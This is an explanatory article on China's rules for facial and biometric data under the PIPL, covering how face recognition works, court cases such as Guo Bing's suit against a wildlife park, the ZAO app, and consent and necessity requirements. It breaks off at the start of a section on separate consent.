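# China's rules on biometric data and its transfer abroad, and what they require of AI applications that use faces

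## How software uses faces, and how Chinese data rules are made

China regulates what companies may do with people's faces mainly through the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which took effect on 1 November 2021. The law treats biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person) as "sensitive personal information", meaning data whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. A company that wants to use such data needs a specific purpose and a real need, must protect the data strictly and, if it relies on consent, must ask for it separately. The company has further duties if it sends the data out of mainland China, even to Hong Kong. Separate rules for facial recognition have applied since June 2025.

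A national standard on face data, available in English as Code of China's *GB/T 41819-2022 Information security technology* (2022), lists the typical uses: matching travellers to their documents at airports and railway stations, unlocking phones, approving payments, and checking who may enter a business park or a housing estate. Other apps turn a selfie into a studio portrait or rate the user's skin. These apps also start from a photograph of a face but need not recognise anyone, and much of the law depends on whether an app recognises people.

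### From selfie to decision

A customer might set up payment by face in a shopping app and use it a week later to buy a coffee. The app photographs the customer's face both times. Most systems then handle the photos in much the same way, and the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the process in detail.

The first step is to capture an image of the face. Many phone cameras automatically find the face, focus on it and adjust the exposure. The app may reject a blurred or badly lit picture and ask for another. It may also check that a live person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo, a screen or a mask.

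A detector then locates the face in the picture, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it. A phone photo may measure 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, while the recognition software typically works on a square of 112 or 256 pixels a side, too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network turns this square into a list of numbers, called the face template. The numbers don't correspond to features a person could point to, whereas the first systems, in the 1960s, used twenty distances such as the width of the mouth and the width of the eyes. Developers train the network on many labelled photos of many people until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

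When the customer first set up the payment, the system stored the template from that selfie, perhaps with the date and the software version. Now it computes a second template and compares the two, usually with simple code that treats each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measures the distance or angle between them. If the resulting similarity score reaches the threshold the system's owner has chosen, the payment goes through.

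People often misread the score as a probability. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 0 to 19,000, and a score of 0.9 does not mean "90 per cent certain". A low score is also weak evidence of a mismatch, since a bad photo of the right person can produce one.

The system has to keep the first template so that it can compare the second one against it. It does not need to keep the second template or either of the photographs. The operator chooses whether to keep them and on whose computers, and that choice is a large part of what Chinese law regulates.

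### Verification, identification and face analysis

The coffee payment is an example of verification, a one-to-one comparison. The customer claims to own the account, and the software checks the claim against one stored template.

Identification is a one-to-many comparison. For example, a camera at a shop door photographs a visitor who has not claimed an identity and may not have noticed the camera. The software compares the visitor's template with a set of stored templates, such as those of big spenders or suspected thieves, and returns the closest matches. Each stored template is linked to a name, a purchase history or some other record, so the shop can use a match to learn about the visitor.

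An app that estimates the age of someone's skin performs face analysis. Its network, trained on photos labelled with ages or skin conditions, produces an estimate directly from the picture. It doesn't need to compare the picture with a stored face or identify the person.

Sources differ on whether face recognition includes face analysis, such as sorting faces by age, sex or race. The National Academies left such sorting out of their study as something not normally considered face recognition. But the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), written for US lawmakers, cites a government audit that put detection, analysis and recognition under one name, and notes that companies sometimes sell analysis tools as recognition tools. In China, the 2025 measures define the technology by its use to distinguish identity, whereas a 2021 interpretation by the Supreme People's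 Court also covers face analysis in public places, according to the law firm CMS in *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection in civil cases* (2021).

Identifying people by their faces is technically distinct from analyzing faces for other purposes, but the two are harder to separate in practice. A system that verifies identity may also estimate age or mood, and a skin app that keeps its users' selfies could later compute face templates from them, whatever it does with them today.

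### Thresholds and mistakes

A recognition system can go wrong in two ways. In a false match it accepts a stranger, and in a false rejection it turns away the right person. Some invented numbers show how the threshold trades one for the other. Say a developer tests the payment app with 1,000 attempts by rightful owners and 1,000 by strangers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owners refused |
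|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 75 | 2 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 | 150 |

A bank would probably choose a high threshold and accept that the software will sometimes reject real customers, while an app that only sorts holiday photos could choose a low one. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more true ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of mistake takes better software or better photos.

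Searching a larger set of faces makes false matches more likely, because each stored face is another chance for error. Suppose that two strangers match once in 10,000 comparisons at the chosen threshold. That rate sounds acceptable for unlocking one phone, but it produces many errors in a shop that compares each visitor with 500 stored faces. The chance that a visitor who is not in the set matches at least one face is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or about 4.9 per cent. With 1,000 such visitors a day, the shop wrongly flags about 49 of them. If the set grows to 10,000 faces, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

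This arithmetic overstates how often well-run systems err, because it holds the threshold fixed and treats every comparison as independent. Operators can raise the threshold as the set grows, and a small increase is enough. The National Academies compare this to height, since the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 is taller than the tallest in a crowd of 1,000, but not by much. The best algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 per cent of searches through police photographs of 12 million people.

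That figure, however, applies to good photographs of people who were in the set. Most visitors to a shop are not in its set, and a ceiling camera records them at an angle and in poor light. The software cannot tell identical twins apart at any usable threshold.

Most face recognition algorithms produce more false matches among women, the very young and the old, and many also do so among East Asians. However, some algorithms developed in China have low false match rates for East Asian faces and higher rates for white ones.

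### Why a leaked face is not like a leaked password

A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The login works only if the user types exactly the right characters. After a leak, the user picks a new password and the old one no longer works.

The National Academies warn that face templates do not give the protection of a one-way hash. With some difficulty, an attacker can turn a template back into a picture that somewhat resembles the original face, and the template can also reveal other facts, such as the person's sex. An impostor needs only a face similar enough to pass the matching threshold, not an exact copy. The victim cannot get a new face. The operator can change its software so that stolen templates no longer work there, but a picture rebuilt from one still shows the same person, and another system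 can compute a new template from it.

Faces are not secret, since anyone can photograph a stranger in the street and many people post their own portraits. A leak often adds the connection between a face and a name, an account or a record of movements. Checks that a live person is in front of the camera can also prevent someone from using a stolen picture to make a payment, although they do not always work.

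### Which Chinese rules bind

Several Chinese bodies issue rules about faces, and a rule's force depends on which body issued it. The Legislation Law, whose English text appears in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), ranks the main kinds. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, describes the law as semi-constitutional in *NPC 2023* (2023). The first three rows below are in order of rank, and the ranking does not include court interpretations or recommended standards.

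| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | PIPL (2021) | Binding; only the constitution stands above it |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Network Data Security Management Regulations (in force 2025) | Binding, but yields to statutes |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" | A ministry or an agency such as the Cyberspace Administration | Facial recognition measures (2025) | Binding, but yields to statutes and State Council regulations |
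| Judicial interpretation | Supreme People's Court | Interpretation on facial recognition (2021) | Binding in court; reach beyond the courts unclear |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The State Council's standards authority | GB/T 41819-2022 on face data | Guidance |

Provinces and large cities add regulations of their own, which may not contradict statutes or State Council regulations.

Most of the detailed requirements are in departmental rules, which the State Council can change or annul if it finds them inappropriate. Under the Legislation Law, a department may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their obligations or expand its own powers without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. This is why the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025)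 open by citing three statutes and a State Council regulation as their basis. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to higher-ranking laws and regulations.

The need for a statutory basis probably limits new rules on faces only loosely. Article 62 of the PIPL, in the translation by Creemers and Webster (2021), *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, puts the Cyberspace Administration in charge of coordinating special rules on facial recognition and artificial intelligence. That mandate will usually give the agency a statutory basis for a new duty.

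Court interpretations tell judges how to apply a statute in general, rather than deciding a particular case. Cao (2021) reported in *New rules to curb misuse of facial recognition tech* that under the 2021 interpretation on faces, which has 16 articles, a shop that scans customers' faces without permission violates their personality rights, the civil-law rights that protect a person's dignity and privacy. The Supreme People's Court's own rules give its interpretations legal effect, according to China Justice Observer, so a company facing a lawsuit has to treat them as law. A company facing a regulator can be less sure, because it is unclear how far the interpretations bind institutions outside the court system, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2021), a blog about the court. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can also review them.

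Standards labelled GB/T are voluntary, even when they are worded as requirements. The T comes from the Chinese word for "recommended", and under the Standardization Law only mandatory standards, labelled plain GB, must be followed, while the state encourages the use of the others (AppInChina, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2017). GB/T 41819-2022, for example, uses the word "shall" throughout, including in its provisions that operators shall offer another method alongside face recognition and shall not nudge people towards using face recognition.

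Even so, a company would be unwise to ignore a GB/T standard. Businesses must announce which standards they apply, and a business is liable under civil law if its product falls short of a standard it has announced. According to a guide the law firm Linklaters updated in June 2026, companies also treat the official guidelines on personal data as a sign of what regulators are likely to expect, although the guidelines lack the force of law. The contents of a standard sometimes appear later in binding rules. For example, the 2025 measures require an alternative for people who do not consent to face verification, and the standard had recommended much the same thing three years earlier.

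### The regulators

China has no independent data protection authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. It plans and coordinates the protection of personal data, drafts most of the detailed rules and reviews the largest and riskiest transfers abroad. It has provincial and local offices and also acts under a Communist Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

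Other departments supervise data within their own fields. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and the app business. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, investigates the theft and sale of personal data and takes over cases in which another regulator suspects a crime. It also issued the 2025 facial recognition measures jointly with the CAC. The market regulator often takes part as well. Under the PIPL, any of these departments may question the people involved, copy contracts and records, and inspect premises. A department may also seal or confiscate equipment if it has evidence that the equipment was used illegally and the department's head approves.

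The division of labour is looser in practice than on paper, because the agencies often act together. In April 2026 the CAC and the two ministries announced a year of joint campaigns (*Announcement by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission*, translated by Sabio, 2026). The targets included schools, hospitals and financial firms that accept only a face as proof of identity when another method would do. By August the authorities had reviewed more than 20,000 apps and software kits of all kinds, ordered fixes to more than 4,000, publicly named over 1,100, and removed or otherwise acted against more than 400 (MLex, *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign*, 2026).

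## Before the law, 2017 to mid-2021: a voluntary standard, a face-swap app and the first lawsuit

Before the PIPL, China had no statute with special rules for face data. Companies that collected it had to follow the general rules on personal data, chiefly the consent rule in the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 41 of that law applies to "network operators", a term that covers most businesses with a website or an app. An operator may collect personal data only if the collection is lawful, legitimate and necessary. It must also publish its rules, explain the purpose, method and scope of the collection, and get the person's consent. Under Article 43, people can demand that an operator delete their data if the operator has broken the law or its agreement with them.

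These articles left many questions open, including whether one tap on "agree" covers face data as well as a phone number, and whether a company may keep a photograph after computing a face template from it. A voluntary standard was the first to address such questions.

### The Personal Information Security Specification

The first version of the Personal Information Security Specification took effect in May 2018. TC260, the national committee for information security standards, developed it with universities, ministry research units and internet companies. Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the later revision. Both versions are voluntary, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But the statutes offered so little detail that the introduction to a 2019 translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, called the standard "the effective centerpiece of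 an emerging system around personal data".

The 2018 version listed biometric data as sensitive information, along with bank account numbers and location data. A company needed explicit consent for everything on the list, meaning that a person who understood what they were agreeing to had to take an affirmative step, such as ticking a box. The only rule specific to biometrics was that a company had to process the data before storing them, for example by keeping only a "summary", which for a face would presumably be the template.

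The drafters began revising the standard within months because they believed loopholes let companies collect too much. The new version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Personal Information Security Specification* (2020), came out in March 2020 and took effect that October. It adds requirements for biometric data. Before collecting a face, a company must tell the person separately why and how it will use the data and how long it will keep them, and then obtain explicit consent. It must store biometric data apart from data about the person's identity. It should not, in principle, store raw samples such as photographs. The standard suggests keeping only the summary, recognizing the face on the device that took the picture, or deleting the picture after recognition.

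In principle, a business also may not share biometric data with another company. If it really needs to, it must give another separate notice that names the recipient and describes the recipient's ability to protect the data, and it must obtain explicit consent again. It may never publish the data.

The limit on raw images has two weaknesses. It applies only "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and the standard expressly exempts companies with a legal duty to keep the images. The standard also assumes, in a note, that a summary usually cannot be turned back into the original data. That is too optimistic for face templates, given the National Academies' warning that they can be reversed.

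The standard's definition of "collect" excludes a company that supplies a tool but never gets access to the user's data, so a skin app that did all its work on the phone would have escaped most of these requirements. Its definition of ordinary consent includes passive consent, such as staying in a marked area after learning that a company collects data there. A shop could not rely on this for face recognition, because biometric data require explicit consent, and walking past a sign is not an affirmative act of the kind the standard describes.

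### ZAO

A company linked to Momo, a Chinese social media and dating group, released the face-swap app ZAO on 30 August 2019. The revision was not ready, so the older rules were still in place. Users uploaded a selfie, and within seconds the app put their face on an actor's body in a short film clip. ZAO topped Apple's chart of free apps in China within days.

Some users then read the terms, which gave ZAO and its affiliates a free, irrevocable, perpetual, transferable and sublicensable right to whatever a user uploaded, including their face. Angry users gave the app the lowest rating, and WeChat, the dominant messaging service, blocked links to it. Other people worried that criminals could use the swapped faces to make payments, but the payment company Alipay said this was not possible on its system.

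ZAO changed its terms within days. It promised to use people's pictures only to improve the app or for purposes they had agreed to, and to remove from its servers whatever users deleted. On 3 September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned Momo's managers. It told the company to examine how it handled personal data, correct its user agreement and collect data lawfully, but announced no fine.

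ZAO's users had, after all, clicked "agree". The Cybersecurity Law required consent but had no specific provision against a company asking for permanent rights over a face in return for a few seconds of video, and the ministry's meeting did not produce a ruling on whether such terms were valid. (Later face-swap cases did reach the courts.)

### Guo Bing and the wildlife park

Two months after ZAO's launch, a university law teacher in Hangzhou sued a local wildlife park in what became known as China's first facial recognition case. Tsinghua University law professor Lao Dongyan (2022) recounts the case and criticises both judgments in *A Legal Analysis of the Judgments in the "First Facial Recognition Case"*.

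The plaintiff, Guo Bing, had bought an annual pass for himself and his wife in April 2019 for 1,360 yuan. The park recorded their names and identity card numbers, photographed them, and took their fingerprints for its entry gates. In July it texted pass holders about activating face recognition. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and warned that anyone who had not registered their face could not enter normally.

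Guo sued on 28 October. He asked the Fuyang District People's Court to declare the compulsory fingerprint and face checks void, order the park to delete his data in front of a third-party witness, and award him compensation. He relied on consumer law and the Cybersecurity Law, under which a business has duties to all its customers.

In November 2020 the court ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan (678 for the lost benefit of the contract and 360 for travel) and to delete the facial data he had supplied with his application, including the photograph. It rejected his other claims. Both sides appealed. In April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld these orders and also ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints, because it no longer used the gates it had collected them for. The Zhejiang High People's Court later refused to reopen the case.

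Both courts treated the case as a contract dispute between equals. They found that Guo had validly consented to the fingerprint check, because a prominent notice had told buyers about it and he had then used the gate. He had never agreed to the face check, so the park had broken its contract by imposing it and owed him compensation. But the courts rejected his main claim, that the park's notices about the face check were void. They held that he had no direct legal interest in the notices' validity because the face check had never become part of his contract.

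So the courts did not decide whether the park could require its other pass holders to use facial recognition. They also declined to find that the park had committed a tort (a civil wrong independent of any contract), although the appeal court came close. The park said it had never turned Guo's photograph into recognition data. The court replied that the park had intended to use the photograph beyond its original purpose, which put Guo's interests in his facial features at risk. Neither court arranged for anyone to verify the deletion.

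Both courts accepted biometric checks as necessary because they were accurate or quick, but neither defined necessity. Lao objects that under the Specification a company may collect only data that the service cannot work without, and that having an employee compare pass holders with their identity cards would have worked well. The courts also thought that Guo still had a free choice because he could buy single tickets. These cost 220 yuan each, so seven visits would have cost more than a year's pass for two. Lao also complains that the courts expected Guo to prove that the park had mishandled his data, when only the park knew how it was stored.

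Some of this criticism would have required the court to go beyond what the law clearly supported at the time. The Specification was voluntary, the PIPL was a draft, and Guo's contract was the only one before the court. Lao accepts that the judges' caution was understandable under heavy public pressure. But the objection about necessity is hard to answer, because if a slightly faster queue makes a face scan necessary, scans would be necessary at almost any gate.

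### The Supreme People's Court steps in

The Civil Code came into force on 1 January 2021, too late to cover the events of 2019. Article 1034 lists biometric data as a kind of personal information, though the Code has no special rules for it. Article 1035 forbids excessive processing and sets conditions much like those of the Cybersecurity Law (consent, published rules and a stated purpose), but does not limit them to network operators.

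In March, state television exposed shops that scanned customers' faces without telling them. The Supreme People's Court published its interpretation on facial recognition in late July, and its vice president, Yang Wanming, acknowledged that the public was "increasingly worried" about the technology, according to IAPP (2021), an association of privacy professionals. The interpretation took effect on 1 August 2021, three months before the PIPL. In the summary by China Justice Observer, a company infringes a person's rights if it:

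- verifies, identifies or analyses faces in a public place in breach of laws or regulations;
- fails to disclose its rules for processing facial information;
- has no consent where the law requires it;
- departs from the stated or agreed use;
- lets the data leak, or lets someone alter or lose them;
- passes the data to others unlawfully; or
- processes them in a way that offends public order.

A company can escape liability if it acted to deal with a public health emergency, protect life or property in an emergency, safeguard public security, or report news in the public interest. It is also protected if it stayed within reasonable limits and what the person agreed to.

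The first item on the list covers facial recognition in hotels, banks, shops, stations and stadiums, but only where its use already violates another law or regulation. *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology*, by the law firm Garrigues, infers that a business would need a clear legal basis to install such a system. In 2021, a shopkeeper had to work out from several general statutes what that basis might be.

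Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme People's Court of China publishes Judicial Interpretation regarding facial recognition* lists three situations in which a company cannot rely on a user's consent to the use of their face: it refused service to people who did not consent, although the service did not need their faces; it bundled the consent with other permissions; or it forced people to consent in some other way. A photo editor can therefore insist on a picture of the user's face in order to retouch it, but a shopping app that demands a face scan before showing its catalogue could not rely on that consent as a defence. SHINE's *China's top court specifies rules for facial recognition* reported that an app must also put its clauses on faces specifically to the user and may not bury them in its general terms.

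A user can also ask a court to strike out a standard term that gives a company an indefinite, irrevocable and sublicensable right to process the user's facial data. ZAO's original terms gave the company almost exactly this right.

Guo would have benefited most from the changes to procedure. Under the interpretation, the company has to prove that it processed the facial data lawfully or that an exemption applies. A successful plaintiff can recover the reasonable cost of investigating and, if the court agrees, of hiring a lawyer. Courts can order a company to stop while a case is pending, and Garrigues notes that prosecutors and consumer associations can sue in the public interest. But the interpretation does not cover processing before 1 August 2021.

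### The residential gate

Article 10 of the interpretation covers housing estates, many of which had replaced keys and cards with face recognition. If the management company makes face recognition the only way in, a resident who objects can ask for another reasonable method, and the courts must support the request. The company may keep using face recognition for everyone else.

A case in Tianjin shows how much difference this made. Gu Cheng lived in a large apartment complex whose manager had used face recognition at the entrances since February 2020. He had let the manager record his face when he moved in, but later objected several times to having no other way to enter. He sued to have his face data deleted, to get another way in and to recover his lawyer's fees. The district court rejected all his claims. It noted that he had no evidence that anyone had leaked or misused the data, and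 it accepted the manager's argument that the pandemic made the system necessary.

In May 2022 the Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision on appeal in *Gu Cheng v. Lanzhou Chengguan Property Services Group* (2022). It found nothing unlawful in the face gate itself, which the property manager had introduced with residents' consent and which had helped during the pandemic. But it saw no evidence that any pandemic rule had required a face gate, and it held that the owners' committee's approval did not entitle the manager to refuse Gu an alternative. The court gave the manager five days to delete Gu's facial data, provide him with another way in and pay him 6,200 yuan for his lawyer's fees.

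Gu needed only to show that he now objected to the system, not that it was unnecessary or that his original consent was invalid. The court applied Article 10 to a system older than the interpretation, presumably because the manager was still using it. The judgment helped only Gu, who was willing to go through two courts. The gate stayed in place for his neighbours, who would each have to make their own request.

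The interpretation probably still applies. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law in the Trial* (2021), an entry in a legal database, lists it as valid. The 2025 facial recognition measures come from government departments, which cannot repeal the court's interpretation.

### The drafts of the PIPL

While these cases were moving through the courts, the legislature published a first draft of the PIPL in October 2020, a month before the first judgment in Guo's case, and a second in April 2021. The first draft already contained the core of the rules on biometric data. In Creemers, Shi and Dudley's translation (2020), its definition of sensitive personal information includes "individual biometric features". The draft required a company to have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity to process such data and, where it relied on consent, to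 obtain separate consent. The company also had to explain why it needed the data and how the processing would affect the person, and to assess the risks beforehand.

The second draft kept all of this. Comparing the first with DigiChina's translation (2021) of the second shows four changes that matter for faces:

| Subject | October 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on or publishing images from cameras in public places | Allowed with separate consent, or where a statute or administrative regulation permits it | Allowed only with separate consent |
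| Limits on all processing | Smallest scope needed for the purpose | Smallest scope, and the method that least affects people's rights |
| Compensation | A company that proves it was not at fault may reduce or avoid liability | A company is liable unless it proves it was not at fault |
| Special rules on facial recognition | Not mentioned | The CAC is to coordinate them |

Both drafts allowed cameras and recognition equipment in public places only where public security required them, and only with clear signs. The drafts differed on whether operators could share the pictures afterwards, as the first row of the table shows. Under the first draft, the State Council could have issued a regulation allowing operators to share them without consent. The second draft removed that possibility, although a later statute could still have created an exception.

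The second change is directly relevant to Guo's case, because a park that could check identity cards instead of faces would have had trouble showing that face scans were the method with the least effect on visitors' rights. The drafters added the words within weeks of the appeal judgment, but nothing in the draft links the change to the judgment.

The second draft named facial recognition only in its instruction to the CAC. The enacted law kept that instruction, which was the mandate for the special rules that followed in 2025. The legislature passed the PIPL on 20 August 2021, less than three weeks after the court's interpretation took effect. It made one more change to the definition of sensitive data, adding the personal data of minors, as the civil law scholar Wang Liming (2022) notes in *Basic Issues in the Protection of Sensitive Personal Information*.

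## The 2021 law: notice, necessity and separate consent for biometric data

Five of the PIPL's 74 articles (28 to 32) make up its section on sensitive data. A company that uses faces has to comply with these and with the general rules for all personal data. To show how the two sets of rules fit together, this section uses the example of a hypothetical French company whose app rates a user's skin from a selfie and also lets people log in with their face.

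### Which companies the law covers

The law applies to anyone who processes personal data inside mainland China. Under Article 3, it also applies to processing abroad if the purpose is to provide products or services to people in the mainland, or if the company analyses or assesses what people there do. Nationality doesn't matter, so the law protects a German living in Shanghai but doesn't cover a Paris shop that scans a Chinese tourist's face.

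The law would probably cover the French company if its app had Chinese menus and prices in yuan. It is less clear whether the law would apply if a few people in China downloaded the French version, because Article 3 does not explain how to tell whom a service is for.

A foreign company that falls under the law must set up an office or appoint a representative in China and report this to the authorities. Under the State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, the report goes to the CAC's office in the city concerned. China may find it hard to fine a company with no assets in the country, but Article 42 of the law lets the CAC blacklist a foreign organisation that violates Chinese citizens' data rights and restrict or forbid transfers of personal data to it.

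The French company is the processor, because it decides why and how to use the selfies. If it hires a cloud provider to compute face templates, the contract must fix the purpose, method and duration of the work, and the company must supervise the provider. The provider may not subcontract without permission, and it must return or delete the data when the contract ends. If the company gives the selfies to a cosmetics brand that will use them for its own purposes, the company must name the brand to its users and obtain their separate consent.

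### The seven legal bases

A company needs a legal basis for whatever it does with personal data. Duan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Brief Comments on the Personal Information Protection Law*, call the law's list of bases a breakthrough, because the Cybersecurity Law had recognised only consent. Article 13 of the PIPL accepts seven:

- the person's consent;
- the need to conclude or perform a contract with the person, or to manage staff under lawful labour rules and collective contracts;
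- the need to fulfil a legal duty;
- the need to respond to a public health emergency, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency;
- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within reasonable limits;
- reasonable use of data that the person has published or that are lawfully public for another reason;
- other circumstances set out in statutes or administrative regulations.

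The list has no equivalent of "legitimate interests", a basis in EU law that lets a company weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. In *Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data*, Paulger and Dorwart (2022) suspect that Chinese regulators were uneasy about letting large technology companies judge which purposes are reasonable. Without that basis, a shop that wants to recognise suspected thieves can't argue that preventing theft matters more than its visitors' objections.

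The French company could argue that it needs the selfie to perform its contract, because it cannot rate skin without an image of it. It could hardly argue the same for face login, because a password would also work.

The legal basis for using public data is of limited use for portraits. Under Article 27, a company may not use public data if the person clearly refuses, and it needs consent if the use has a major effect on the person's rights. Courts may also consider who the person meant to see the picture. Duan and colleagues describe a 2019 Beijing Internet Court case about a search engine that displayed an identification photo from an alumni network. The court held that the plaintiff had posted the photo to socialise with a particular group, not to publish it to everyone online. The case predates the PIPL, but the same reasoning would make it hard to justify a face search engine built from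 people's social media pictures.

### When consent is valid

Article 14 requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. This leaves little room for the passive consent that the 2020 Specification accepted for ordinary data. A company must ask again if it changes the purpose or method of processing, or the kinds of data it processes. For example, the French company would need new consent before computing face templates from selfies it had collected only for skin ratings.

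People can withdraw their consent under Article 15, and the company must give them a convenient way to do so. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, but the company must then delete the data without waiting for a request. If deletion is technically difficult or a legal retention period has not expired, the company may only store and protect the data.

Article 16 forbids a company to refuse service because someone withholds or withdraws consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service. Whether it needs the data depends on how the service is defined, since a payment app needs a face scan only if the service is face payment in particular. Paulger and Dorwart explain that Chinese rules separate a product's core functions from its ancillary ones, and they give face payment as an example of an ancillary function in a payment app. A company may turn away people who withhold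 data that a core function needs, but it may not require them to use ancillary functions. The French company can therefore decline to rate the skin of someone who sends no selfie, but it must offer another way to log in to people who don't want to use face login.

The State Council's regulation adds that a company may not keep asking people for consent after they have clearly refused. In January 2026 the CAC also published draft rules for apps, summarised in *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage* (Jiang, 2026). Under the draft, an app could ask for the permissions a function needs only once the user opened that function.

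### What the company has to explain

Before processing any personal data, a company must give its name and contact details and explain:

- why and how it will use the data;
- which kinds of data it will use and how long it will keep them;
- how people can exercise their rights.

Article 17 requires this notice to be prominent and easy to understand. For sensitive data, Article 30 also requires the company to explain why it needs the data and how the processing affects the person's rights and interests. Both articles apply whether or not the company relies on consent. The main exceptions are cases where a law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, and emergencies, when the company may give notice afterwards.

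A sentence such as "we use your face to improve your experience" would satisfy neither article. An adequate notice for face login might explain that the app will store a face template until the user turns the function off, that a thief might use the template to impersonate the user, and that the user can log in with a password instead.

The national standard on sensitive data, GB/T 45574-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, gives more detail on the form of the notice. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New National Standard on Security Requirements for Sensitive Personal Information* (2025) lists the methods the standard accepts, including pop-up windows, text messages and voice prompts. An app that collects sensitive data continuously should keep reminding the user, for example with an icon in the status bar. The standard is voluntary, but the firm has seen Chinese courts refer to such standards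 when deciding whether a company has complied with the law.

### The three conditions for sensitive data

Article 28 defines sensitive data by how easily a leak or illegal use could cause harm. Creemers and Webster's translation refers to "grave harm" to safety and property, but the Chinese text has no word for "grave". A company therefore cannot treat data as ordinary merely because the likely harm is moderate.

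The three conditions for processing biometric data (a specific purpose, a sufficient need and strict protection) apply even if people consent. A gym without a sufficient need to scan its members' faces cannot lawfully do so, even if they sign a consent form.

The law does not define "sufficient necessity". Article 6 gives some guidance by requiring every company to collect no more data than its purpose requires and to choose the method that least affects people's rights. The 2025 standard adds that a company should not collect sensitive data if ordinary data would achieve the same purpose, and should collect sensitive data only while the person is using the function that needs it.

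A company can try to get around the necessity requirement by describing its purpose narrowly. For example, it could define the purpose as "logging in by face", which requires a face scan, rather than "logging in", which does not. If courts accepted the narrower description, the necessity test would prohibit almost no uses of face data. But always insisting on the broader one would ban face login even for people who prefer it. A sensible compromise would be to accept convenience as a reason only where people have a real alternative, which is roughly the approach of the 2025 measures on facial recognition.

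The law also leaves "strict protection" undefined, though Article 51 requires every processor to take measures such as encryption, staff training and an emergency plan. According to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025), companies should, under the new standard, encrypt sensitive data in storage and in transit, store it separately, and check every month who has had access to it. A company with sensitive data on more than 100,000 people should also put a member of its management in charge of protecting it and check the background of staff in key positions.

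### Is an ordinary photograph biometric data?

Article 28 lists biometric data as an example of sensitive data but does not define the term. A face template clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a holiday photo of the same face does, since it might never be used to recognise anyone.

The 2020 Specification listed "facial recognition features", and lawyers disagreed about whether these included photographs. Soon after the first judgment in Guo's case, the law firm Guantao argued that "face photo" was not a legal term and that not all such photos should be classed as biometric data.

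A guide that TC260 published in September 2024 largely supports Guantao. It lists "face" as an example of biometric data, but Conventus Law's *Sensitive personal information in China* says the guide describes such data as the product of technical processing that can identify a person. CMS's *China Releases Practical Guide for Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* concludes that "face information" in the guide means data used for face recognition. Mayer Brown's *PRC Guidelines on Identifying Sensitive Personal Information* (2024) shows that the guide lists photos of identity cards in a residual category. That entry would be largely redundant if every picture of a face were already biometric data.

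GB/T 45574-2025 essentially adopts the guide's method and examples, according to DLA Piper, and the risk of harm remains decisive. A company may treat a listed kind of data as ordinary if a leak or misuse would not easily cause harm, but Morgan Lewis notes that this exception doesn't apply to data that a law or regulation classifies as sensitive. The PIPL names biometric data, so a company that stores face templates probably can't use the exception. Ordinary data can also become sensitive when combined. In the car industry, rules in force since October 2021 class images of drivers, passengers and people outside the car as sensitive, according to CMS.

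The guide's definition and the statute's harm test can lead to different answers. The definition depends on whether someone uses the photo for face recognition, while the harm test depends on what could happen after a leak or illegal use. A thief can compute a template from any clear portrait, so a leak of a million well-lit selfies with names and phone numbers would be dangerous even if the company that collected them had never used face recognition. A literal reading of the harm test that covered every named portrait, including those on a company's staff page, would go too far, because the harm must follow easily and anyone can already copy the staff page.

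The best reading is probably that a photo becomes biometric data when someone uses it for recognition, and that other photos can still be sensitive if a leak would easily cause harm. Wang Liming supports a flexible approach of this kind, arguing that the statutory criteria should come first but that context also matters. Some typical cases would then come out as follows:

| Picture | Probable status | Reason |
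|---|---|---|
| Selfie that an app turns into a face template | Biometric, so sensitive | The app uses it for recognition |
| Group photo in a company newsletter | Ordinary | No recognition, and little risk from a leak |
| Large set of clear portraits with names and phone numbers | Sensitive | The combination makes fraud easier |
| Photo of an identity card | Sensitive | The guide lists it |
| Photo of a rash, sent to a clinic | Sensitive | It is medical data |
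| Portrait of an identifiable 10-year-old | Sensitive | All data about children under 14 are sensitive |

A cautious company can avoid deciding which of its users' portraits are sensitive by treating them all as sensitive, which mainly requires an extra consent screen and better security. This is harder when the company sends photos abroad, because the export rules set lower limits for sensitive data.

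### Separate consent

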